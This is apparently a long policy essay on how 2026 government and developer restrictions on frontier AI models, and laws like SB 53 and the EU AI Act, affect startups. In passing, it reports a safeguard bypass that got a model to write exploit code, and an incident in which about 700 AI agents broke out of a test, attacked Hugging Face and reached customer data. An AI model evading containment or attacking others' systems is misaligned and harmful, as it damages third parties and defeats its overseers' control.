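On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who look for weaknesses in software to fix them.

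On Thursday night Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic kept them up, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

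Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which cites a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Although it didn't require a complete shutdown, Anthropic cut off everybody. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

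The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the export controls. David Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026). A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials had given no details and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). If that's right, approval before release doesn't guarantee that a model will stay on sale.

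They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. In one case Fable 5 went further and wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, a later model in the Chinese series that Cursor built on, and Anthropic's own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at the company's request, also told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion.

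Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis doubtful. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia and China, but his restriction applied to people from every foreign country. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

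The essay's main doubt is whether letting somebody use a hosted model counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company can "export" technology to a foreigner inside the United States, but only by releasing it to them. Somebody who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters. The department has treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

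The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with access to a model can distill it from its answers. But the rules on releases inside the country don't cover compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it. According to the essay, there is no reason to treat a model's answers more strictly than compiled software.

The order was discretionary and applied to two named models. It had no compute threshold or revenue test, and the department hadn't published any criteria that a developer or its customers could have checked beforehand. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, but nobody outside the government can tell where that threshold lies.

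Kessler testified that the letter hadn't needed formal sign-off from other departments, and said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Four members of the House had already asked Lutnick what his criteria were and whether he had judged other models, including open-weight ones, by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Two of them, Obernolte and Franklin, backed the FRONTIER Act the following month.

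The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the effects of laws like SB 53. California, New York and Illinois don't require developers to get a licence before they release a model. The EU's law is closer to Lutnick's order, because Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall would cut off European startups just as suddenly, though the Commission can first hold a structured dialogue with the developer.

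### What startups lost

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, but its older models kept working, including the most recent of them, Claude Opus 4.8 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A startup that had moved its product to Fable 5 could usually move it back to an older model, with worse results. Engine's *Predicable, consistent policy and open source key to startup competitiveness* says the shutdown disrupted organisations using the models, but it doesn't give examples or estimate the cost.

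The best-documented case is Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion sued the US government on June 23, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)). In its complaint, Legion also claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and describes the model as integral to building and running its platform (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)).

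The claim that losing Fable 5 was "existential" for Legion is hard to believe. The model had been on sale for less than four days when it became unavailable, so unless Legion had early access, its product must have run on something else the week before. Competitors that used Anthropic's models lost Fable 5 too.

Legion's fear of falling behind would have been more realistic if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, because competitors with only American staff would have kept the model while Legion's Canadian developers lost it.

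Service returned in stages, starting with selected organisations. In a letter of June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left Fable 5 blocked (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

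The model that returned was slightly less useful to some startups. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Opus 4.8 answers those instead, so a startup that sells a coding tool would sometimes get an answer from the weaker model.

By a rough estimate, an outage could cost a startup more than compliance costs passed on by its supplier. Fable 5 was offline for 18 full days. The startup in the earlier pricing example, with $5 million in annual revenue, earns about $247,000 in that time. If it lost a tenth of that because its product got worse, the outage would cost it about $25,000, five times the $5,000 a year it would pay if its supplier passed on the whole of a $50 million compliance bill.

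The one-tenth figure is a guess, and the loss depends heavily on preparation. A startup that has tested its product on a second developer's model might lose almost nothing. One that has written all its prompts and tests around a single model could lose much more if that model becomes unavailable, whether because of a government order, a technical failure or the supplier's decision to retire it.

### Who gets new models first

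Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). On June 26, OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

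OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. It sent the government names and got feedback, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and it wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default".

Most startups had no way to apply for a place in the preview. According to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, the company chose participants from organisations with an OpenAI account representative and offered no application form or waiting list. A startup that signed up online and pays by card is unlikely to have a representative. Even companies that had tested earlier versions weren't guaranteed access.

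Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* reports that founders at the Axios roundtable three weeks earlier had worried that regulators would give big tech companies first access to frontier models. In this case the government wanted a short list of customers, and OpenAI's requirement that customers have an account representative probably favored large ones. The security concern caused the delay, but OpenAI's ordinary way of managing customers helped decide who was exempt from it.

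The administration cleared the model on July 7 (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and OpenAI released it broadly two days later (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). The thirteen-day wait was short, but still long enough to matter in a market where models improve every few months.

The preview also held back GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper version that OpenAI says performs about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. The startup in the pricing example spends $1 million a year on model access. If it could have moved all its work from GPT-5.5 to Terra, the 13-day delay cost it about $18,000 in savings.

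Giving some companies early access to a model makes sense for cybersecurity. A company that maintains widely used software can find and fix flaws in that software before attackers get the model, while a tutoring startup has no comparable security reason to get it early. But a general-purpose model can also write code and draft contracts, so the companies that get it early for security reasons can use it to improve products that compete with a startup's.

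President Trump's executive order of June 2 could make such head starts routine. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access. If few of those partners are small companies, startups will face the same disadvantage with each major release.

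### Conditions in suppliers' contracts

Once a startup has access to a model, the supplier's terms and safeguards limit what the startup can do with it. When customers use Fable 5, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days so that it can detect and study attempts to get around the safeguards. It admits that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A startup that has promised a law firm or hospital that no supplier will store the client's data must renegotiate or use another model.

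OpenAI's safeguards can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Flagged activity can also lead to a review of the whole account, so a startup that sends thousands of users' requests through one account could come under suspicion because of a single malicious user. OpenAI warns that the checks sometimes block legitimate work, especially in biology and cybersecurity.

Identity checks are another condition of access. OpenAI has a separate program for cybersecurity work that includes identity verification, but passing that check didn't get anyone into the GPT-5.6 preview. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). With such controls, a startup with remote staff or foreign customers would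 have to collect documents it otherwise has no reason to see.

Security doesn't explain all of these limits. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model, which protects the supplier's business. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 with a hidden limit on its use for AI research, and dropped the policy a day later after complaints (Goldman (2026)). The limit would have affected startups that build AI tools, among others, and they couldn't have planned for it because it was hidden.

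Frontier laws can make some of these conditions harder to remove. If a large developer has promised a filter or a customer check in its SB 53 framework and then drops it, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's AI Act gives developers a more direct legal reason to include the contract terms Orrick recommends, which limit fine-tuning and require modifications to be reported, because developers need this information to keep their own documentation accurate.

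### Restrictions that no rule required

Anthropic has since restricted access without being ordered to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

Anthropic's pause affects a founder waiting for the next Claude much as the June preview affected those waiting for GPT-5.6. The founder can keep using the models already on sale or switch to a competitor that hasn't paused. Repealing SB 53 wouldn't speed up the release, because Anthropic itself decided to pause. The June order may have made the company more cautious about weak filters, but its long-standing worries about misuse would have done that too.

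The table sorts the main restrictions by who imposed them and why.

| Restriction | Who decided | Main cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, June 12 to July 1 | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended it to all users | Security concern, enforced by a discretionary order | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 limited to around 20 companies | White House and OpenAI | Security concern; OpenAI's account system shaped the list | Axios; OpenAI |
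| New filter on Fable 5 that stops more harmless coding requests | Anthropic, working with the government | Security concern, under pressure from the order | Anthropic |
| 30-day storage of customers' data | Anthropic | Security concern | Anthropic |
| Hidden limit on AI research with Fable 5 | Anthropic | No law; could be safety, commercial advantage or both | Goldman |
| Very fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol for selected customers | OpenAI | Limited computing capacity | OpenAI |
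| Pause on general release of new frontier models | Anthropic | Security concern | Amodei |

None of these interruptions in access appears to have a frontier law as its main cause. Most result from security concerns that would exist without SB 53, so supporters of frontier laws can fairly say that startups are wrong to blame those laws. Opponents can answer that the same concerns could lead lawmakers to put the government's informal powers into law, which would make interruptions more predictable but not necessarily rarer.

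### Models withheld from Europe

European startups have had to wait for models too, though the best-known delays had little to do with frontier rules. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment there. Its terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions, though people there could still use products that contained them. A startup in Paris therefore couldn't build on these versions, but an American competitor could, and could sell the result in Paris.

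Meta's dispute with European regulators at the time was mainly about privacy law. Meta had planned to train models on Europeans' public posts, and Ireland's data protection authority had asked it to wait. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models didn't begin until August 2025. Meta knew they were coming and may have been considering them too, but a higher compute threshold in the Act wouldn't have settled whether Meta could train on the posts.

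Other delays had similar causes. Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 after the Irish authority asked for more information about privacy. Apple held back AI features on its phones in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

Some evidence also suggests that the Act's model rules don't keep frontier models out of Europe. Anthropic restored Fable 5 for users globally in July 2026, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had been in force for eleven months. But the Commission couldn't fine anyone until that August, so developers' behaviour in 2027 will be a better test.

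### Open-weight models as a fallback

A startup that has its own copy of an open-weight model avoids most of these restrictions. Nobody else can switch the copy off, check its users' nationality or store its customers' data. If Anthropic's tests are right, such a startup also would have lost little on the task that caused the June shutdown, because Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5 did.

But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which has made them a target for restrictions. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which comes close to the leading American models, and late that month it published the parameters under an open licence. Engine reports that some administration officials said Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's most powerful model on a large scale. Others in the administration were already pushing to limit access to Chinese models, including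 open ones.

The industry objected quickly. According to Engine, hundreds of the largest AI companies signed letters, as did startups, and a new coalition formed to defend open models. Engine argues that officials are confusing distillation, which is a way of training a model, with publishing a model's parameters, which is a way of distributing it. Companies that keep their parameters secret also use distillation. Engine says a ban on open models would punish startups that had copied nothing, and wouldn't stop a laboratory from distilling American models and selling the result through an API.

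The officials' concern is also reasonable. If a foreign company can cheaply copy the abilities of a model that cost billions to develop, American developers have less reason to invest, and the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Engine agrees that preventing theft is a good aim and that sanctions, export controls or import restrictions might sometimes be appropriate. It wants officials to explain how they choose among these tools and to base the choice on widely accepted evidence.

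Anthropic's public complaint is about distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic has frequently accused foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek of distilling its models. Objecting to distillation doesn't require objecting to open-weight models in general. Still, limits on Kimi K3 would remove a cheap competitor to Claude, so Anthropic would benefit commercially whatever its reasons. That lends some support in this case to Sacks's charge that the company doesn't want competition, though his own former colleagues in the administration would impose the limits.

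A restriction based on a model's country of origin would apply regardless of the model's size or its developer's revenue. It would affect a two-person startup as much as Airbnb, and a compute threshold wouldn't protect either company.

The cost to a startup would depend on how much it had changed the model. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter replacement on a billion tokens would cost about $600 in computing at the chip prices used earlier, so most of the expense would come from testing the new version. Many startups rent open models from a hosting company instead of running their own copies, and they could suddenly lose access if the host stopped offering Chinese models.

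Cursor would have a much bigger problem. If a ban forced it to start again from an American or European model, repeating its own training for Composer 2.5 would cost about $24 million in computing alone.

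## What happened to smaller firms under other thresholds and the first frontier laws

Officials have not yet banned Chinese models, and they used older powers for the restrictions of June 2026. Any effects of the frontier laws themselves should date from January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, or from August, when the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers. There is still little evidence from those months. Economists know more about older rules with size thresholds because companies have had years to respond to them.

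### SB 53's first eleven months

The companies known to have published frameworks under SB 53 are large. Anthropic released one in December 2025, just before the law took effect. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its own in May 2026. In it, OpenAI promises to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control, but it then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any ratings.

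The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026. It had already accused the company in February over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies, and points out that it assessed the newer models under a different internal framework.

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53, and no startup seems to have announced that the law covers it. The law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the lack of fines on small companies doesn't show whether they met any lighter duties they had under it.

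The year's most serious incident also fell outside SB 53. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test, attacked Hugging Face, the site where many startups get their open-weight models, and got into five customer datasets. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not think the attack met the law's threshold for reporting. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report a break-in at a far smaller company. The harm to Hugging Face is better documented than any cost of compliance for a smaller company so far.

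California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16 under its Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of profits, and court orders to stop the practices. The state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but told the public about only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026).

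The suit matters to startups because neither of these laws has a compute threshold or a revenue test. Attorney General Rob Bonta said a company shouldn't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards, and that the same principle applies to a car or a toy. A ten-person company that let its agents loose on other people's servers could face the same claims, as could one that advertised safety checks it never ran. Defending such a case would be expensive even if the startup won, and it would need a lawyer just to answer a subpoena properly. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

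Bonta's office says it is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office has limited staff and good reasons to start with the largest companies, but SB 53's exemptions don't restrict what it can do under other laws.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a long report on the state laws by John Bailey, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. AEI is a free-market think tank, so this endorsement is some evidence that the duties look tolerable even to people who usually worry about regulation. But it is an endorsement of the laws' design, and it doesn't show how they affect startups.

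The other report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and twelve colleagues, 2026), comes from the Carnegie Endowment. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI's risks before lawmakers decide what else to do, and treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to work out. Some of the writers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the answer, including Anthropic and the state office that receives incident reports.

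The reports that California's SB 53 requires will be of little use in settling whether regulation of frontier models affects startups. Developers have to report on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and incidents, but not on whether they raised API prices or turned away small customers. Even years of thorough reports might not show whether the law had made a tutoring app more expensive to run.

### The first months of EU enforcement

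The EU's basic duties apply to small developers too, so evidence of a burden on startups should appear there first. In August 2025, the Commission's list of companies that had signed its code of practice for general-purpose models had about two dozen names. It included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as much smaller companies such as Pleias, a Paris startup that trains language models on openly licensed text, and Bria, which makes image generators. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

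Small companies have therefore taken on some of Europe's paperwork, and some may have signed because signing helps them sell to cautious customers. We can't tell from the list what compliance cost them or how many others decided not to train a model.

There is no sign yet that the Commission has fined a startup under the rules on models. Even large developers seem unsure what they have to report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code, and hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The essay partly blames unclear wording in the Act. A startup whose heavily fine-tuned model counts as a systemic-risk model is unlikely to find the wording any clearer, since it would have fewer lawyers than OpenAI.

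In 2022, when the Act was still a draft, the appliedAI Institute, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI, ran the best-known survey of European AI startups. It asked 113 startups and 15 venture capital firms about the draft. Half of the startups expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving out of the EU. A third thought the Act would class their systems as high-risk, which suggests that they were mostly worried about the rules on uses. The startups were predicting how they would respond to a draft, and nobody seems to have followed up to find out how many left.

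### Advice to comply voluntarily

Some startups may adopt SB 53's practices although the law doesn't require them to. The law firm Mintz (2025) wrote soon after the bill's signing that voluntary alignment "can signal institutional readiness" and reduce the risk to a company's reputation. The National Law Review reprinted this advice under the heading "Strategic positioning for startups". Brookings expects that large customers, investors and acquirers may start looking for these practices, which would give startups a reason to adopt them.

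This is the mildest form of the imitation channel, and so far the evidence for it consists of predictions. Law firms also earn money by helping companies comply. But the prediction is plausible because an investor can easily add another question to a checklist, and a founder who wants the money will answer it even if it makes little sense for the company. A startup that calls Claude through an API has no parameters to protect from theft, so its framework would mostly summarize Anthropic's.

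### Why nobody can measure the effect on investment yet

No published study appears to have compared startup funding or the number of new companies in California with places that have no frontier law. The usual method would be a difference-in-differences estimate:

effect = (California after − California before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The comparison group is meant to show what would have happened in California without the law. It does this poorly because a startup in Austin buys the same models at the same prices as one in San Francisco. If SB 53 raised API prices by 1%, both would pay the increase, and subtracting one group's results from the other's would remove the effect that Engine worries about. The method could detect only effects specific to California, such as founders moving away to avoid the law.

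Chance also hides small effects. Suppose California's AI startups close 200 early funding deals a month, and a comparison group closes the same number. Over eleven months before the law and eleven months after it, each group would have about 2,200 deals in each period. If deals arrive at random, the estimated effect has a standard error (its typical error from chance alone) of about:

√(4 ÷ 2,200) ≈ 4.3%

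A researcher could then be reasonably confident of detecting only an effect larger than about 8%. In the earlier example, a supplier's whole compliance bill, passed on to a startup, came to 0.1% of the startup's revenue, which would be too small to detect in these data.

Counting dollars instead of deals makes the problem worse. If the state's AI companies raise $100 billion in a year and one laboratory raises $40 billion of that, closing its deal in January instead of December would move $40 billion from one year's total to the next, a far larger change than a law is likely to cause.

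Investors also began to respond before the law took effect. They had watched the fight over SB 1047 since early 2024, so there may be no clean "before" period. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI came halfway through the "after" period. New York and Illinois will start enforcing their own laws in January 2027, which removes two of the states most similar to California from the comparison group.

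The effects in Europe are no easier to study, because any comparison with the United States would mix the effects of Europe's rules on models with those of its rules on uses, its privacy law and its smaller pool of venture capital. Enforcement has also lasted only four months, which is less time than many startups take to raise a round of funding.

### French companies that stop at 49 employees

The best-studied size threshold is in French labor law. At 50 employees, a French company had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and follow a longer procedure for large layoffs. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these rules from records of French companies from 1995 to 2007.

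In most countries, the number of companies falls smoothly as size increases. But in France, there were more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50. Some of those with 49 would have grown a little larger without the rules that apply from 50 employees.

The economists estimate the cost of the rules from this bulge by assuming that better managers run larger companies and that each manager chooses the most profitable size. A manager whose best size would be 52 employees compares the profit from three more workers with the cost of the extra rules, and may stay at 49. One whose best size is 200 accepts the rules. The size of the bulge so depends on how expensive the rules are. The number of larger companies also helps with the estimate, because a purely fixed cost would hardly affect a company with 1,000 employees, while a cost that grows with every worker would make large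 companies smaller too.

They found that the rules cost about as much as a 2.3% tax on labor. If wages can't easily fall, the country loses an estimated 3.4% of GDP, mainly because workers lose jobs. If wages adjust fully, the estimated loss is 1.3%. These estimates depend much more on the model than the bulge does.

Part of the bulge may come from companies that had 50 or more workers but reported 49. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), at France's statistics office, found a much smaller bulge in payroll declarations than in tax records.

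Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied innovation at the same threshold in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies just below 50 employees were less likely to innovate, and their innovation increased less than other companies' when demand for their products grew. A new product is worth less to a company if selling it would take the company over the threshold. The economists estimate that the rules reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was in small improvements, while radical inventions seemed unaffected, presumably because they were valuable enough to justify growing past the threshold.

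A similar calculation shows which AI companies might stay below the states' $500 million revenue test. A company gains from staying below it only if:

profit margin × (potential revenue − $500 million) < yearly cost of the heavier duties

If the duties cost $20 million a year and the company keeps 10% of each extra dollar as profit, it would stay below the threshold if its potential revenue were less than $700 million. If the duties cost only $562,000, Rinehart's highest estimate for New York, that figure would fall to about $506 million. Only a few frontier developers could be in either range at one time. Most would be growing fast, and their investors would object to turning away customers to save a fraction of a percent.

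Staying below the compute threshold would be much easier for a company than staying small was for French companies, which had to give up workers to do it. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.01 × 10^26 gives up about 2% of the training run, loses almost nothing in quality, and avoids every duty in the state laws. Outsiders might never notice, because their estimates of training compute are too rough to show a cluster of models just below 10^26 FLOP.

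If developers kept their models just below a threshold, startups that buy models would hardly be harmed, since a model just below it is about as useful as one just above. Young laboratories would be harmed if they kept their models small for years to avoid a law, and the French results on innovation are a reason to watch for that. But the French rules imposed heavy costs per worker, while SB 53's lighter duties require little more than a short report.

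### Banks below the Dodd-Frank thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US law passed in response to the financial crisis, set size thresholds for banks. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets had to run yearly stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe recession, and stricter rules began at $50 billion. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) compared banks of different sizes before and after the act and found that those just below the thresholds grew more slowly afterwards, much as the French companies did.

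Smaller banks also complained that examiners had begun to expect them to follow practices designed for large banks. People in the industry called this "trickle-down" regulation. An examiner who spends one month at a large bank and the next at a small one may come to see the large bank's methods as good practice. The small bank can object that the law doesn't require those methods, but it may hesitate because it needs the examiner's good opinion.

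In May 2012 the federal banking agencies responded to the complaint by stating that they neither required nor expected banks with $10 billion or less in assets to run the act's stress tests. They would not have needed to say this if the threshold had been clear to everyone in practice.

The cost of the trickle-down is hard to estimate. Peirce, Robinson and Stratmann (2014), in *How Are Small Banks Faring under Dodd-Frank?*, surveyed about 200 banks below $10 billion and found that the median bank had gone from one compliance employee to two, a real expense for a small bank. But the survey had no comparison group, and banks with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Dodd-Frank's new mortgage rules also applied directly to small banks, so the second employee may have been handling those rather than rules meant for larger banks. The Mercatus Center, which published the survey, generally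 favors less regulation.

Another part of the act shows that an exemption can work well. It capped the fees that banks with more than $10 billion in assets collect when their customers pay by debit card. Small banks feared that card networks would cut their fees too. According to Federal Reserve data, the average fee roughly halved for the large banks but fell only slightly for the exempt ones. The networks had chosen to set separate fees for the two groups, which kept the small banks' business. A size exemption can therefore depend on whether a private intermediary finds it worthwhile to treat small customers differently.

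Congress raised the main thresholds in 2018, including the one for company-run stress tests, which went from $10 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of thousands of startups, was among the banks that got lighter treatment. It failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed its own looser supervision, though the bank's managers had also made a bad bet on interest rates. For a few days, the bank's customers did not know whether they could pay their staff. A threshold that is too high can hurt startups when a company they depend on is just below it.

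AI startups have no equivalent of the examiners who visit small banks every year or so, and none of the state laws sends officials to inspect them. If large developers' practices spread to startups, they will more likely do so through the customers, investors and insurers that check a company before signing a contract. A regulator can correct its own examiners with a public statement, as the banking agencies did, but it can't correct a venture capital firm's checklist that way.

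### Sustainability questionnaires for small suppliers

The EU's 2022 Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive spread to smaller firms mainly through private companies. It was to make about 50,000 companies publish data on matters such as emissions and working conditions. Most small companies were exempt, but a large company's report had to cover its value chain, including its suppliers, so it sent them questionnaires to get data that only they had.

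The drafters anticipated part of this problem, and the original directive limited how much information the official reporting standards could require from small suppliers. But the limit applied only to the standards, so a large company's purchasing department could still ask for more. A supplier exempt from the law could get a different form from each of twenty large customers. If each form took five hours, the supplier would spend 100 hours a year filling them in.

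The European Commission proposed changes in February 2025, and lawmakers agreed on a final version that December. They raised the reporting threshold to more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, so fewer companies have to report. They also gave companies with up to 1,000 employees a right to refuse requests that go beyond a voluntary standard for small businesses. The first draft of that standard has a basic part with eleven disclosures and an extended part that adds nine. A supplier can fill it in once and send the same answers to everyone who asks.

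No careful study measured how many requests suppliers received or how much it cost to answer them. The evidence comes from business associations, which wanted the directive cut back, and from the lawmakers' decision to act. Companies also ask suppliers about emissions for other reasons, so they would have sent some of the questionnaires anyway. A right to refuse may not help small suppliers much, because a supplier that turns down a request from its largest customer can still lose the contract.

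This case fits startups that sell to frontier developers better than those that only buy API access. Large companies questioned their suppliers because they had a duty to report on them, and the state frontier laws contain no duty to report on customers. A startup that only buys API access therefore has less to fear than a small manufacturer did. But a large developer could want security audits and background checks from everyone who handles its systems, including companies like the one in Engine's example, which stores and labels another startup's training data.

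The closest EU equivalent to the questionnaires is the contract terms that Orrick recommends for customers who fine-tune a model. Lawmakers could borrow the remedy too, by publishing one short form for reporting a modification and letting startups decline to fill in anything longer. This would have been a useful addition to the AI Act because few modifications are large enough to matter.

### The GDPR, apps and venture capital

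Opponents of AI regulation often cite research on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and to let people see and delete their data. The law applies to companies of any size. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees can skip some record-keeping, but not if they handle personal data regularly, as nearly every app does.

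Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters.

Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, so their loss may not have mattered much. The economists worry more about the apps that nobody launched. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so if half as many people try, some successful ones are lost along with the failures. Using a model of demand and entry, the economists estimate that the law reduces the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

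The study's main weakness is its comparison over time. The law applied to any app that served Europeans, wherever its developer was, so there was no similar group of unaffected apps for comparison. Google was also removing low-quality apps from its store in those years, which could have caused some of the fall.

In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, first published in 2018, Jia, Jin and Wagman compared funding for EU and American technology companies before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%. Because these declines are relative, an unusually strong year for American funding in 2018 would make EU funding seem to fall even if it had stayed the same. The first version of the study also covered only the first few months after the change,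 when uncertainty about the law was highest.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside companies that supply them with advertising, analytics and similar services. In the week after the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among the suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Website owners who share responsibility for a supplier's mistakes will prefer a supplier they have heard of. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

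These studies are good evidence for Midha's claim that fixed compliance costs hurt small companies most. They are much weaker evidence about SB 53, which doesn't impose those costs on small companies. An app developer with one employee had to comply with the GDPR from its first European user, while a startup that uses an API has no duties under SB 53 however many users it gets. The GDPR results are closer to what might happen under a frontier law without thresholds, which California's lawmakers added the revenue test to avoid.

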